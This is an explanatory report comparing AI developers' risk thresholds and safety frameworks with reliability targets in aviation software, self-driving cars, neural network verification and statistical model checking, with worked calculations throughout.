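Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle because they limit what people care about. A company could measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, and so avoid spending heavily on the smaller one. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is ready, that whatever risk it poses must be acceptable. A risk threshold also leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

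But a limit is only as useful as the estimate a company compares with it. Tests of what a model can do are much less uncertain than estimates of the harm it will cause, so Koessler and colleagues recommend, as a compromise, that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

Suppose a government will tolerate an added risk of 1 in 1,000 a year of a catastrophic attack. Analysts believe that 20 groups attempt one each year and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so the existing risk is about 2 in 1,000. A model that multiplied every group's chance by 1.5 would add 1 in 1,000, which is the limit. The company then works out what test score corresponds to that much help and uses it as its capability threshold. Its evaluators no longer have to estimate the number of groups attempting attacks each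 time they test a model.

The threshold still depends on the original estimate. If 200 groups were attempting attacks instead of 20, a model just below the threshold could add ten times the tolerated risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. A company that crossed a risk threshold might have to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. A regulator could also set two limits, as in British nuclear safety. There, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million, and operators must keep risks between the two as low as reasonably practicable.

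This is a good compromise, but it gives companies a lot of discretion. A company could find that its capability threshold allowed too much risk and keep the threshold anyway, because the capability was very beneficial or the risk estimate seemed unreliable. Koessler and colleagues recognise that companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates, and suggest outside assessors and checks by regulators. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits.

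The compromise also assumes that capability tests give clear answers. Their results are probably still clearer than risk estimates, but the gap has narrowed since 2024, as Anthropic's ambiguous biology results showed.

### What a capability threshold leaves out

A capability threshold describes something a model could do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, but not how much harm the company is prepared to accept. The public can't tell from the threshold whether the company would accept a 1 in 100 chance of an attack each year or only 1 in a million. The company makes that choice anyway when it decides which safeguards are good enough, but outsiders can't see what it chose.

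The same threshold can therefore permit very different risks. If two companies have equally capable models and equally good safeguards, but one has a hundred times as many malicious users, its model will probably do more harm. Risk also depends on how well society can defend itself, which changes after the company writes its policy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes the related criticism that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out what a developer must do as capability rises but include little about who may obtain that capability.

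The error can also make a threshold too strict. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies seemed to consider whether a capability could cause a catastrophe but neglect how likely it was to do so. A company might then restrict a useful model to prevent an attack that almost nobody is able or willing to carry out.

Thresholds based on computing power measure risk even less directly than capability thresholds do, because computing power is only a rough guide to capability, which is itself only a rough guide to risk. Koessler and colleagues would use them only as a first filter to pick out models that need closer attention. The EU AI Act uses its threshold of 10²⁵ calculations mainly this way.

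The NRC's target for core damage also leaves out the number of deaths. But the NRC has published the health objectives behind the target, so critics can check whether meeting the target is enough to meet the objectives. Nobody can check a capability threshold this way without a stated limit on harm.

### Attempts to restore a numerical limit

Setting a goal does not require reliable estimates. The NRC published its goals in 1986, and four years later it still called the estimates too uncertain for licensing. Campos and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research organisation SaferAI, want AI developers to take a similar step. Their framework starts with a risk tolerance, preferably expressed as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. Until developers can measure severity well, they can describe a harmful event in words and set a numerical limit on its probability. The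 paper's example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

The developer then turns this tolerance into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards, such as the share of attacks they block. For any level of danger, the safeguards must be strong enough to keep the risk within the tolerance.

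In the earlier example, the existing risk was 2 in 1,000 a year and the government would accept an additional 1 in 1,000. If a model multiplies attackers' chance of success by *m*, and safeguards block a share *s* of the extra risk, the model adds 0.002 × (*m* − 1) × (1 − *s*). To stay within the limit, the developer needs the following safeguards:

| The model multiplies attackers' chance of success by | Share of the extra risk that safeguards must block |
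|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 6 | 90% |
| 11 | 95% |
| 26 | 98% |

If the best available safeguards block 90%, the developer cannot go beyond a multiplier of 6. Campos and colleagues would require it to halt development until it had better safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to do this.

Filling in the left-hand column is the hard part. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts, supported by measurements. Experts might decide which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would become the test, and the score would have a practical meaning that most benchmarks lack, though it would be only as accurate as the experts' judgment.

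A numerical limit is useful because it is easier to criticise. In the example of 10% a year, the chance of at least one such attack over ten years is 65%. The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to each developer or to all of them together. Campos and colleagues describe a risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI, but they ask each developer to set one as long as regulators have not. If twelve developers each had a separate limit of 10% and reached it, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one attack in a single year would be 72%.

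Regulators in other industries have also had to choose between separate limits for each hazard and one combined limit. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, according to Koessler and colleagues, but regulators replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The strictness of limits also varies by industry and country. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the frequency that regulators accept ranges from one in a million years to one in 100 billion years. In aviation and nuclear power, however, a public authority set the limit.

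Governments have asked AI companies for much less. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. The commitment allowed them to define these thresholds by capability, so a company could keep its promise without stating a probability.

Some developers have adopted one part of a numerical risk limit, a threshold for the severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that xAI set a misuse threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither attached a probability, which is a serious omission because almost any capable model has some chance of contributing to 100 deaths, and the company still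 has to decide how large a chance is too large. Nvidia had a formula that multiplied likelihood, severity and observability, but did not seem to connect it to particular scenarios.

### How twelve companies' frameworks scored

The same SaferAI assessment judged the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, which came from the framework of Campos and colleagues and covered four equally weighted areas. The assessors scored each company from 0% to 100% on every criterion, according to how fully its framework dealt with the subject. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more checked it for consistency.

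Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. The assessors calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the group's best practice on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Combined best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
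| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The last column helps to distinguish what companies don't know how to do from what they have not chosen to do. Most companies could improve their governance greatly by copying one another. Only G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had a formal management committee for risk, and seven of the twelve companies did not mention internal audit. Even the combined best practice scored only 39% on risk analysis. The assessors suggest that the methods may not exist yet, which supports the case for a fallback in risk analysis but not in governance.

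Scores were especially low on risk tolerance, where the highest was Meta's 22%. No company stated a limit that combined probability with severity, or explained how it had decided what risk to accept. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Companies could set such a limit today, since they already run the tests.

The scores warrant some caution because the assessors looked only at published frameworks and gave credit for having a process, whether or not it was any good. A company could score badly despite excellent private practices, or score well while breaking its promises. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The assessment covers frameworks from before February 2026, so Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy.

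SaferAI was not a neutral judge, because three of the assessment's six authors had helped write the framework that supplied the criteria, and SaferAI had contributed to G42's policy, which came third. Different criteria can give very different results. Google DeepMind scored 20% both here and in another project, AI Lab Watch, but Meta scored 21% here and 5% there. The 54% is also uncertain, because nobody has shown that one company could follow all the best practices at once. Some of these practices came from companies without the most advanced models, which may find it easier to make strict promises. The finding that companies left out the probability of harm is more reliable than any of the percentages, because anyone can check it by reading the frameworks.

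Some companies also made their capability thresholds less precise. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of AI substantially accelerating AI research, but the next version referred only to "historical rates". A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and in July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds, so it could no longer be used to argue that Grok 4 had exceeded a capability threshold. xAI may have had other reasons for the changes, but it gave no clear justification for them.

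## Aircraft software: a failure rate too low to test

Unlike most AI companies, aviation regulators have a numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure. For software, they assess how the manufacturer developed it rather than asking for proof that it meets the limit, because the test would take hundreds of thousands of years.

### Where one in a billion comes from

A failure is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on large aircraft from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that no single failure may cause a catastrophe and that every catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable". This means a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

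British regulators worked out the figure from the rules they had written for Concorde in the 1960s:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. About 10% of them resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems, so such accidents should happen less than once in 10 million hours.
3. An aircraft was assumed to have no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions. An equal share for each is one in a billion.

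The figure of 100 was a convenient assumption, because adding up the real probabilities of every hazard was impractical. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the number.

This limit is less extreme than it sounds. A failure at this rate has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). If each aircraft had 100 such failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, the fleet would suffer about ten catastrophes in that time.

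### Why nobody can test for it

Engineers can measure how often hardware wears out. Software, however, fails because of design mistakes that are in every copy from the start, and only when a flight produces the conditions that expose one.

Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of *p* per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*pt*). To claim with confidence 1 − *a* that the rate is below *p*, a tester has to run the program for so long that a program failing at rate *p* would have had only a chance *a* of surviving. Setting e^(−*pt*) equal to *a* gives

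*t* = ln(1/*a*) / *p*.

For a rate of one in a billion and 99% confidence, *t* is about 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 53 years. When *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) reviewed the evidence on aircraft software, about 22,000 certified jets were in service worldwide. If all of them had run the same program for 3,000 hours a year, the test would have taken 70 years.

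These figures assume that the program never fails. If it does fail and the programmers correct it, they have a new program, and the correction may have introduced a new fault. The tests must also resemble real flights, including the rare conditions that nobody thought of. (The same arithmetic limits statistical model checking, which estimates a failure rate by running a system many times.)

One possible shortcut is to remove faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using data from six experimental programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and the last fault would take about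 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, this wait would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After nearly twelve times as much testing, the average time between failures was less than four times as long. Testers find the frequent faults first and are left with the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

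### Three versions of the same program

Another possible shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and use the output that at least two of the versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could then verify each version's failure rate with a feasible number of tests and calculate the failure rate of the combined system.

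In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately but from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that determines whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases.

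Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the number expected if they failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles themselves, which is true in theory but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order. About half of the faults involved at least two programs.

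The experiment showed that independence is not a safe assumption. That conclusion holds even though the programmers were students working on one small problem, because it does not require all programs to share faults. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that voting is useless, and later experiments suggested that several versions are more reliable than one, though by much less than independence would imply.

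The assumption also cannot be checked at the level aviation needs. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A test lasting a year would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate of 3 in 100 million per hour, but the true rate would be more than 300 times as high.

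Voting among program versions may become more popular now that language models have made code easier to produce. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started generating many versions from one specification. Versions written by the same model seem even less likely to be independent than versions written by students told not to talk to each other.

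### What regulators accept instead

Butler and Finelli concluded that regulators had to either accept a less demanding target or give up on proving reliability by experiment. Regulators chose the second option. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process meant to prevent design mistakes and catch any that occur.

The guidelines for software are called DO-178. Industry and regulators published the first edition in 1982 and finished the current one, DO-178C, in 2011. Manufacturers may propose another method, but DO-178C is the usual one, and European regulators accept it too. It assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst thing that could happen if it failed. Each level has a list of objectives, such as reviews, tests and records. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives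 the number of objectives in the previous edition, DO-178B:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew that can't cope | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 28 |
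| E | None | No limit | 0 |

DO-178C's totals differ slightly from those of DO-178B, but *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) describes DO-178C as an update, not a substantial revision.

At Level A, the manufacturer must be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. People who did not write the software must do some of the checks. The tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, suppose the software allows reverse thrust only if the pilot has selected it and either the wheels are spinning or the aircraft's weight is on them. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough to show that each condition matters. Because engineers must derive the tests from the requirements, any code that the tests never reach is either unnecessary or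 does something that is not in the requirements.

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check all this itself, so it delegates much of the work to engineers who are employed by the manufacturer but approved by the FAA. Rushby acknowledges that this looks like a conflict of interest, but argues that these engineers know the system better than an outsider would and that there are more of them.

The arrangement began as a response to a gap in knowledge, but it has no expiry date and has been the normal standard for four decades. Littlewood and Strigini quote the guidelines of their time, which left out numerical targets for software because the available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the current guidelines, which give almost the same reason.

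### Does good process produce reliable software?

The main objection is that nobody has shown how much safer any of these objectives makes an aircraft. Rushby, in *Scientific Certification*, notes that approaches of this type have "no causal or evidential link from processes to goals". In the table, Level A software must fail a hundred times less often than Level B software, but it has to meet only one more objective, along with more independent checking. Daniels cites a study of aircraft software that found no significant difference in the number of anomalies between the two levels, and reports that no public data exist on the defect rate at any level.

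A method's good record would not quickly provide enough confidence either. If a method has produced *n* successful systems in *n* attempts, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 successes this is 95%, which is high for most purposes but too low for an airliner.

Defenders of DO-178 reply that it works. In 2014 Daniels wrote that no aircraft had been lost in passenger service because of a software failure. Such a record can show that the failure rate is low. Suppose 22,000 jets fly 3,000 hours a year for ten years, or 660 million hours. If none is lost to software, the formula gives 99% confidence that the average rate for all software failures together is below 7 in a billion per hour. The Concorde regulators had allowed 100 in a billion for all system failures together.

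But this is an average over many designs, most of them well established, so it is weak evidence about the next design. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, less than two years after the type entered service. On both flights, a new program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

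The software did what its requirements specified, so DO-178 had arguably worked as intended. The mistake was in the requirements and the safety analysis behind them. Boeing had not classed an unwanted activation as catastrophic, so the ban on single points of failure did not apply. Daniels had already noted that in most computer-related incidents the software correctly followed a requirement that turned out to be unsafe. Holloway and Graydon find that DO-178C depends on a separate process for getting the requirements right. Congress changed the certification law in 2020, and the FAA's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting how systems can fail and how quickly pilots can respond.

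The record therefore supports DO-178 as part of a larger system that includes cautious design, experienced companies and thorough accident investigations. Nobody knows how much each part contributes, and Daniels worries that a manufacturer trying to save money could drop the part that matters most.

### Counting the evidence from before the test

The testing formula leaves out everything engineers know before the test begins. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge by starting from a prior belief about the failure rate and updating it as the program runs. Littlewood and Strigini showed that, for someone with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for *t* hours without failing has only a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without failing.

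Experts usually know more than this but can rarely express their whole belief in numbers. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) addresses the case of an expert who can state only part of it. Conservative Bayesian inference, which grew out of this work, uses the part the expert can state and assumes the worst about the rest.

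For software developed under DO-178, the expert might, for example, give a 90% probability that the program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. In the worst case for the claim, the other 10% is assigned to a failure rate *p* just above one in a billion per hour, because such a program would be the hardest to tell from a perfect one. The odds that the program is perfect start at 9 to 1, and 99% confidence requires 99 to 1, so the test must multiply them by 11. Running without failure for *t* hours multiplies them by e^(*pt*), so the required *t* is ln(11)/*p*, or 2.4 billion hours.

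| Confidence before testing that the program is perfect | Failure-free hours needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.6 billion |
| 90% | 2.4 billion |
| 98% | 0.7 billion |
| 99% | None |

The prior belief does nearly all the work. Testing becomes feasible only when the expert was almost convinced already.

The method is more useful for predicting the near future. If a program has run for a million hours without failing, someone with the same 90% prior can put its chance of running for another million at 97% or more, compared with 50% for someone who started with no knowledge. This may help explain why certification seems to work. A new aircraft starts with a small fleet, and each year of safe flying supports a prediction about a slightly larger fleet.

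The calculation depends on justifying the 90% probability of perfection, and no data exist to convert compliance with DO-178C into such a probability. A vaguer belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, doesn't help. The rate could be only just below one in a million, and in that worst case no amount of testing would establish a rate of one in a billion. The calculation also assumes that future flights will resemble past ones and that nobody changes the software.

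### Self-driving cars

Cars have a much easier target. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND published *Driving to Safety* in 2016. At 30 miles an hour, that is some 300 times the aviation limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a self-driving car would still have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before putting them on the road.

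Companies put driverless cars on the road before they had this evidence. Waymo, the largest American operator, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Average drivers would have caused about 1.4 deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would have shown little. The fleet was growing quickly and has probably since passed 275 million miles, the distance needed if there are no deaths. But in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Waymo does not seem to have been at fault, but if that death counts, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

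Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence on them is stronger. Waymo reported about 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and about 90% fewer with serious injuries. These are the company's own comparisons, but the differences are too large to be chance. A lower death rate is therefore likely, though these figures don't measure it. Waymo also updated its software many times, so no single version drove all those miles.

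### Machine learning in aircraft

DO-178C suits programs that people write line by line. The behaviour of a neural network depends on millions of numbers learned from data, and an engineer can't trace any one of them to a requirement. Testing every decision in the code also reveals almost nothing, because a network performs much the same arithmetic on every input. A few tests could cover all the code without showing whether the network recognises a runway in fog.

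In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes an approach it calls learning assurance. EASA asks developers to show that their data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, to control the training process, and to give evidence that the model will perform well on new inputs. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. In November 2025 EASA began turning these ideas into formal guidance with a public proposal. An industry committee run by the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been drafting a corresponding process standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, which starts with models that stop learning before they enter service.

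These rules again assess the process because nobody can measure the result, but they lack the decades of safe flying that support DO-178. A better fallback is to require less of the neural network. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing systems so that no program has to be ultra-reliable. They cited draft British nuclear guidance that did not allow anyone to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

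Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and a simple conventional monitor misses one such error in 100,000. Together they would fail once in a billion hours. Demonstrating the two separate rates at 99% confidence would take about 46,000 hours of testing for the network and 460,000 trials for the monitor, all without a failure, which is feasible with many copies and a good simulator. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the monitor doesn't tend to fail on the same cases as the network, so it should use different sensors and a different method. Engineers would still have to argue for that independence, because they could not confirm it by testing the combined system to one failure in a billion hours.

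## Statistical model checking: sampling in place of proof

Aviation regulators rely on a careful process because no feasible test can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion. A proof could demonstrate it, because a proof covers every case. In model checking, a computer attempts such a proof by examining every state that a system can reach, but most useful systems have too many states. The fallback is statistical model checking, in which engineers simulate the system many times, count the failures, and calculate how far the true failure rate could be from the observed rate.

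### Why exhaustive checking fails

Suppose a lift serves four floors, its door is open or closed, and it is moving or still. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. To prove that the lift never moves with its door open, a model checker starts from the initial state, follows every step the controller allows, and lists the states it reaches until it finds no new ones. If the lift isn't moving with its door open in any of them, the property holds for every possible sequence of events. If the checker does find such a state, it prints the steps that led there, so the engineer knows what to repair.

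Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states. Thirty variables make about a billion states, which a computer can handle, but three hundred make about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Modern checkers can process large groups of similar states together, but the number of states eventually becomes too large for them too. Speeds and distances add to the problem because they can take infinitely many values.

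### What researchers proved about ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified aircraft computers might not have enough memory for it. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and scores five possible instructions: do nothing, or make a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

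In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove that these networks would give sensible advice. Each network has 300 artificial neurons that pass on a positive input and output zero for a negative one, so each neuron is either on or off. Once it is fixed which neurons are on, a computer only has to do simple linear arithmetic. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, the same number as before, which is too many to check one by one.

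Their method, also called Reluplex, starts without assuming which neurons are on, and repairs any neuron whose output doesn't match its input. It handles the "on" and "off" cases separately only for neurons it has repaired five times. After splitting about a tenth of the neurons this way, it could often determine the state of all the others.

Katz and colleagues ran 171 checks covering ten properties, which produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples; five checks ran out of time. For instance, they proved that 42 networks never produce the advice to do nothing when another aircraft is directly ahead in the situations they specified. Thirty-five of the counterexamples concerned a property that turned out to be unnecessary. The other revealed a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining the network.

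Some of the original checks took days. By 2023, the organisers of an annual contest for verification tools allowed 116 seconds for each, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes neural network verification as an open problem.

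One difficulty is that computers round numbers. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct result. Ladner and colleagues describe a similar problem with counterexamples. When a network's output is very close to the limit, the order in which a computer does the sums can determine whether it violates the property.

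### What nobody proved about the aircraft

Even if a network always advises a turn, the drone can still hit another aircraft if it turns too late or the advice changes. Katz and colleagues proved properties of a single piece of advice. To show that the drone avoids collisions, they would have had to prove something about a long series of instructions, together with the movement of both aircraft.

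Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted this. They started from every position in which the aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards one second at a time to see whether a normal flight could have led there. They found collisions even though they made the task easier for the system by assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to each instruction, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. When they restricted the drone's speed more tightly, they proved that a version with rounded inputs was safe.

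The networks were a compressed version of an early prototype, so the result does not show that any drone in service is unsafe. But it shows how little the proofs about individual networks established. Bak and Tran also left out noisy sensors, delayed responses and intruders that turn, all of which a real system must handle. According to *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), researchers had also found the original proposal for the wider ACAS X family unsafe. They later proved a neural version of its vertical system correct in some special cases and incorrect in others.

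### The method step by step

Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, recommend simulation partly because it is simple and works for many kinds of system. For ACAS Xu, it would go as follows:

1. **State a property that each run either satisfies or violates.** For example, the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude.
2. **Build a simulator with realistic randomness.** It draws the speeds, headings, sensor errors and response times for each encounter from distributions based on real flights.
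3. **Run it many times independently.** Nothing that happens in one run may affect the next.
4. **Count the violations and calculate a bound.** The bound states how far the observed rate could be from the true one, and with what confidence.

The choice of distribution matters as much as the count. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) compares three ways to measure how often the ACAS Xu networks violate one of the properties from 2017. One method computes the exact rate, which took at least four hours per network. Another produces guaranteed upper and lower limits, which were less than 0.7 percentage points apart within an hour. The third uses sampling to find an upper limit that is correct with high probability. All three treat every combination of inputs as equally likely, but some combinations are more likely than others in real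 encounters, so even the exact rate is not the rate at which the networks would give bad advice in flight.

### Hoeffding's bound

The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a bound in 1963 that works for any true failure rate. After *N* independent runs, the probability that the observed rate is wrong by *ε* or more is at most 2 exp(−2*Nε*²). If engineers will accept a probability *δ* of such an error, they need

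*N* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²).

For an error of 0.01 (one percentage point) and 95% confidence, *δ* is 0.05 and ln(40) is about 3.689. Dividing by 0.0002 gives 18,445 runs.

The number of states does not appear in the formula. The lift with 16 states and a system with 10⁹⁰ need the same 18,445 runs, which is why sampling succeeds where exhaustive checking fails. Higher confidence is also cheap, but precision is expensive:

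| Margin of error | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 185 | 381 |
| 1 percentage point | 18,445 | 38,005 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1.8 million | 3.8 million |
| 0.01 percentage points | 184 million | 380 million |

Hoeffding's bound is loose when failures are rare, because it has to hold even for a system that fails half the time, which is the worst case. Developers had tested the ACAS X logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Hoeffding's bound would put the true collision rate within 0.11 percentage points, or 1,100 in a million, of the observed rate. If none of the encounters had ended in a collision, the formula for failure-free tests would have put the true rate below about 2 in a million.

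### Wald's sequential test

A regulator often needs to know only whether the failure rate is low enough, not the rate itself. Abraham Wald's sequential test, published in 1945, determines this with fewer runs by checking after each one whether there is enough evidence to stop. *Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking* (2011) sets out the two thresholds at which the test stops.

Suppose the choice is between a failure rate of 1% and one of 0.1%, with at most a 5% chance of error each way. The tester keeps a running ratio of how well the two rates explain the results:

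- A clean run has a probability of 0.999 under the lower rate and 0.99 under the higher, so it multiplies the ratio by about 1.009 in favour of the lower rate.
- A failure is ten times as likely under the higher rate, so it divides the ratio by 10.
- The test stops when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 in favour of either rate.

The test accepts the lower rate after 326 clean runs, because 1.009 (more exactly 0.999/0.99) must be multiplied by itself 326 times to reach 19. Each failure adds about 254 to the number of clean runs needed. The test accepts the higher rate if two failures occur within the first 185 runs, but one failure is never enough.

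If the true rate is 0.1%, the test takes roughly 400 runs on average. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits would need about 630. But the 5% error limits apply only when the true rate is at least 1% or at most 0.1%. A system with a rate of 0.4% could pass or fail, and would probably take longest to test.

The guarantee also assumes that the tester runs the test once. If a developer whose system has a 1% failure rate can run the test five times and submit the best result, its chance of passing rises from at most 5% to as much as 23%. A regulator should therefore require developers to register each test before they begin it, or run the tests itself.

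### Rare events

Sampling takes many more runs when failures are very rare. To estimate a failure rate of one in a million with a typical error of 10%, engineers need to see about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million runs of plain random sampling. At one second per run, that takes just over a day on a thousand processors. Estimating a rate of one in a billion with the same precision would take more than three years.

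Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making the rare event common in the simulator and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a sensor fault occurs in one encounter in 100,000, and one fault in ten causes a collision, for an overall rate of one in a million. Engineers can simulate the fault in half of all encounters. Because this is 50,000 times the real rate, they count each collision as 1/50,000 of a collision. They need about 1,900 runs instead of 100 million.

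But the engineers have to know what causes the failures. If one more encounter in a million ended in a collision without any sensor fault, the true rate would be twice as high. The 1,900 runs would almost certainly include no such collision, so the engineers would report half the true rate with a misleadingly small margin of error.

Splitting suits failures that develop in stages. Suppose one encounter in 100 brings the aircraft within a mile of each other, one in 100 of those brings them within 2,000 feet, and one in 100 of those ends in a near collision. Engineers save the simulation whenever it reaches a new stage and restart many copies from that point with fresh random numbers. They estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them to get one in a million. Reaching the same 10% error takes about 90,000 partial runs. Splitting does not help when a failure has no earlier stages,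 as when a single unusual input crashes a program.

### What the estimate does not cover

The 95% confidence level in Hoeffding's bound accounts only for random sampling error. If the simulator is wrong, more runs only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of AI systems that plan by predicting the results of their actions, Yu (2026) warns that a model's predictive accuracy is not enough to infer safety. For example, a simulator could predict 99.9% of ordinary flight correctly but still get the last second before a collision wrong.

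Conditions can also change after the test, sometimes because of the system itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that passes a million-mile test. If other drivers learn that the car always gives way and start to cut in front of it, the failure rate measured in the test no longer applies.

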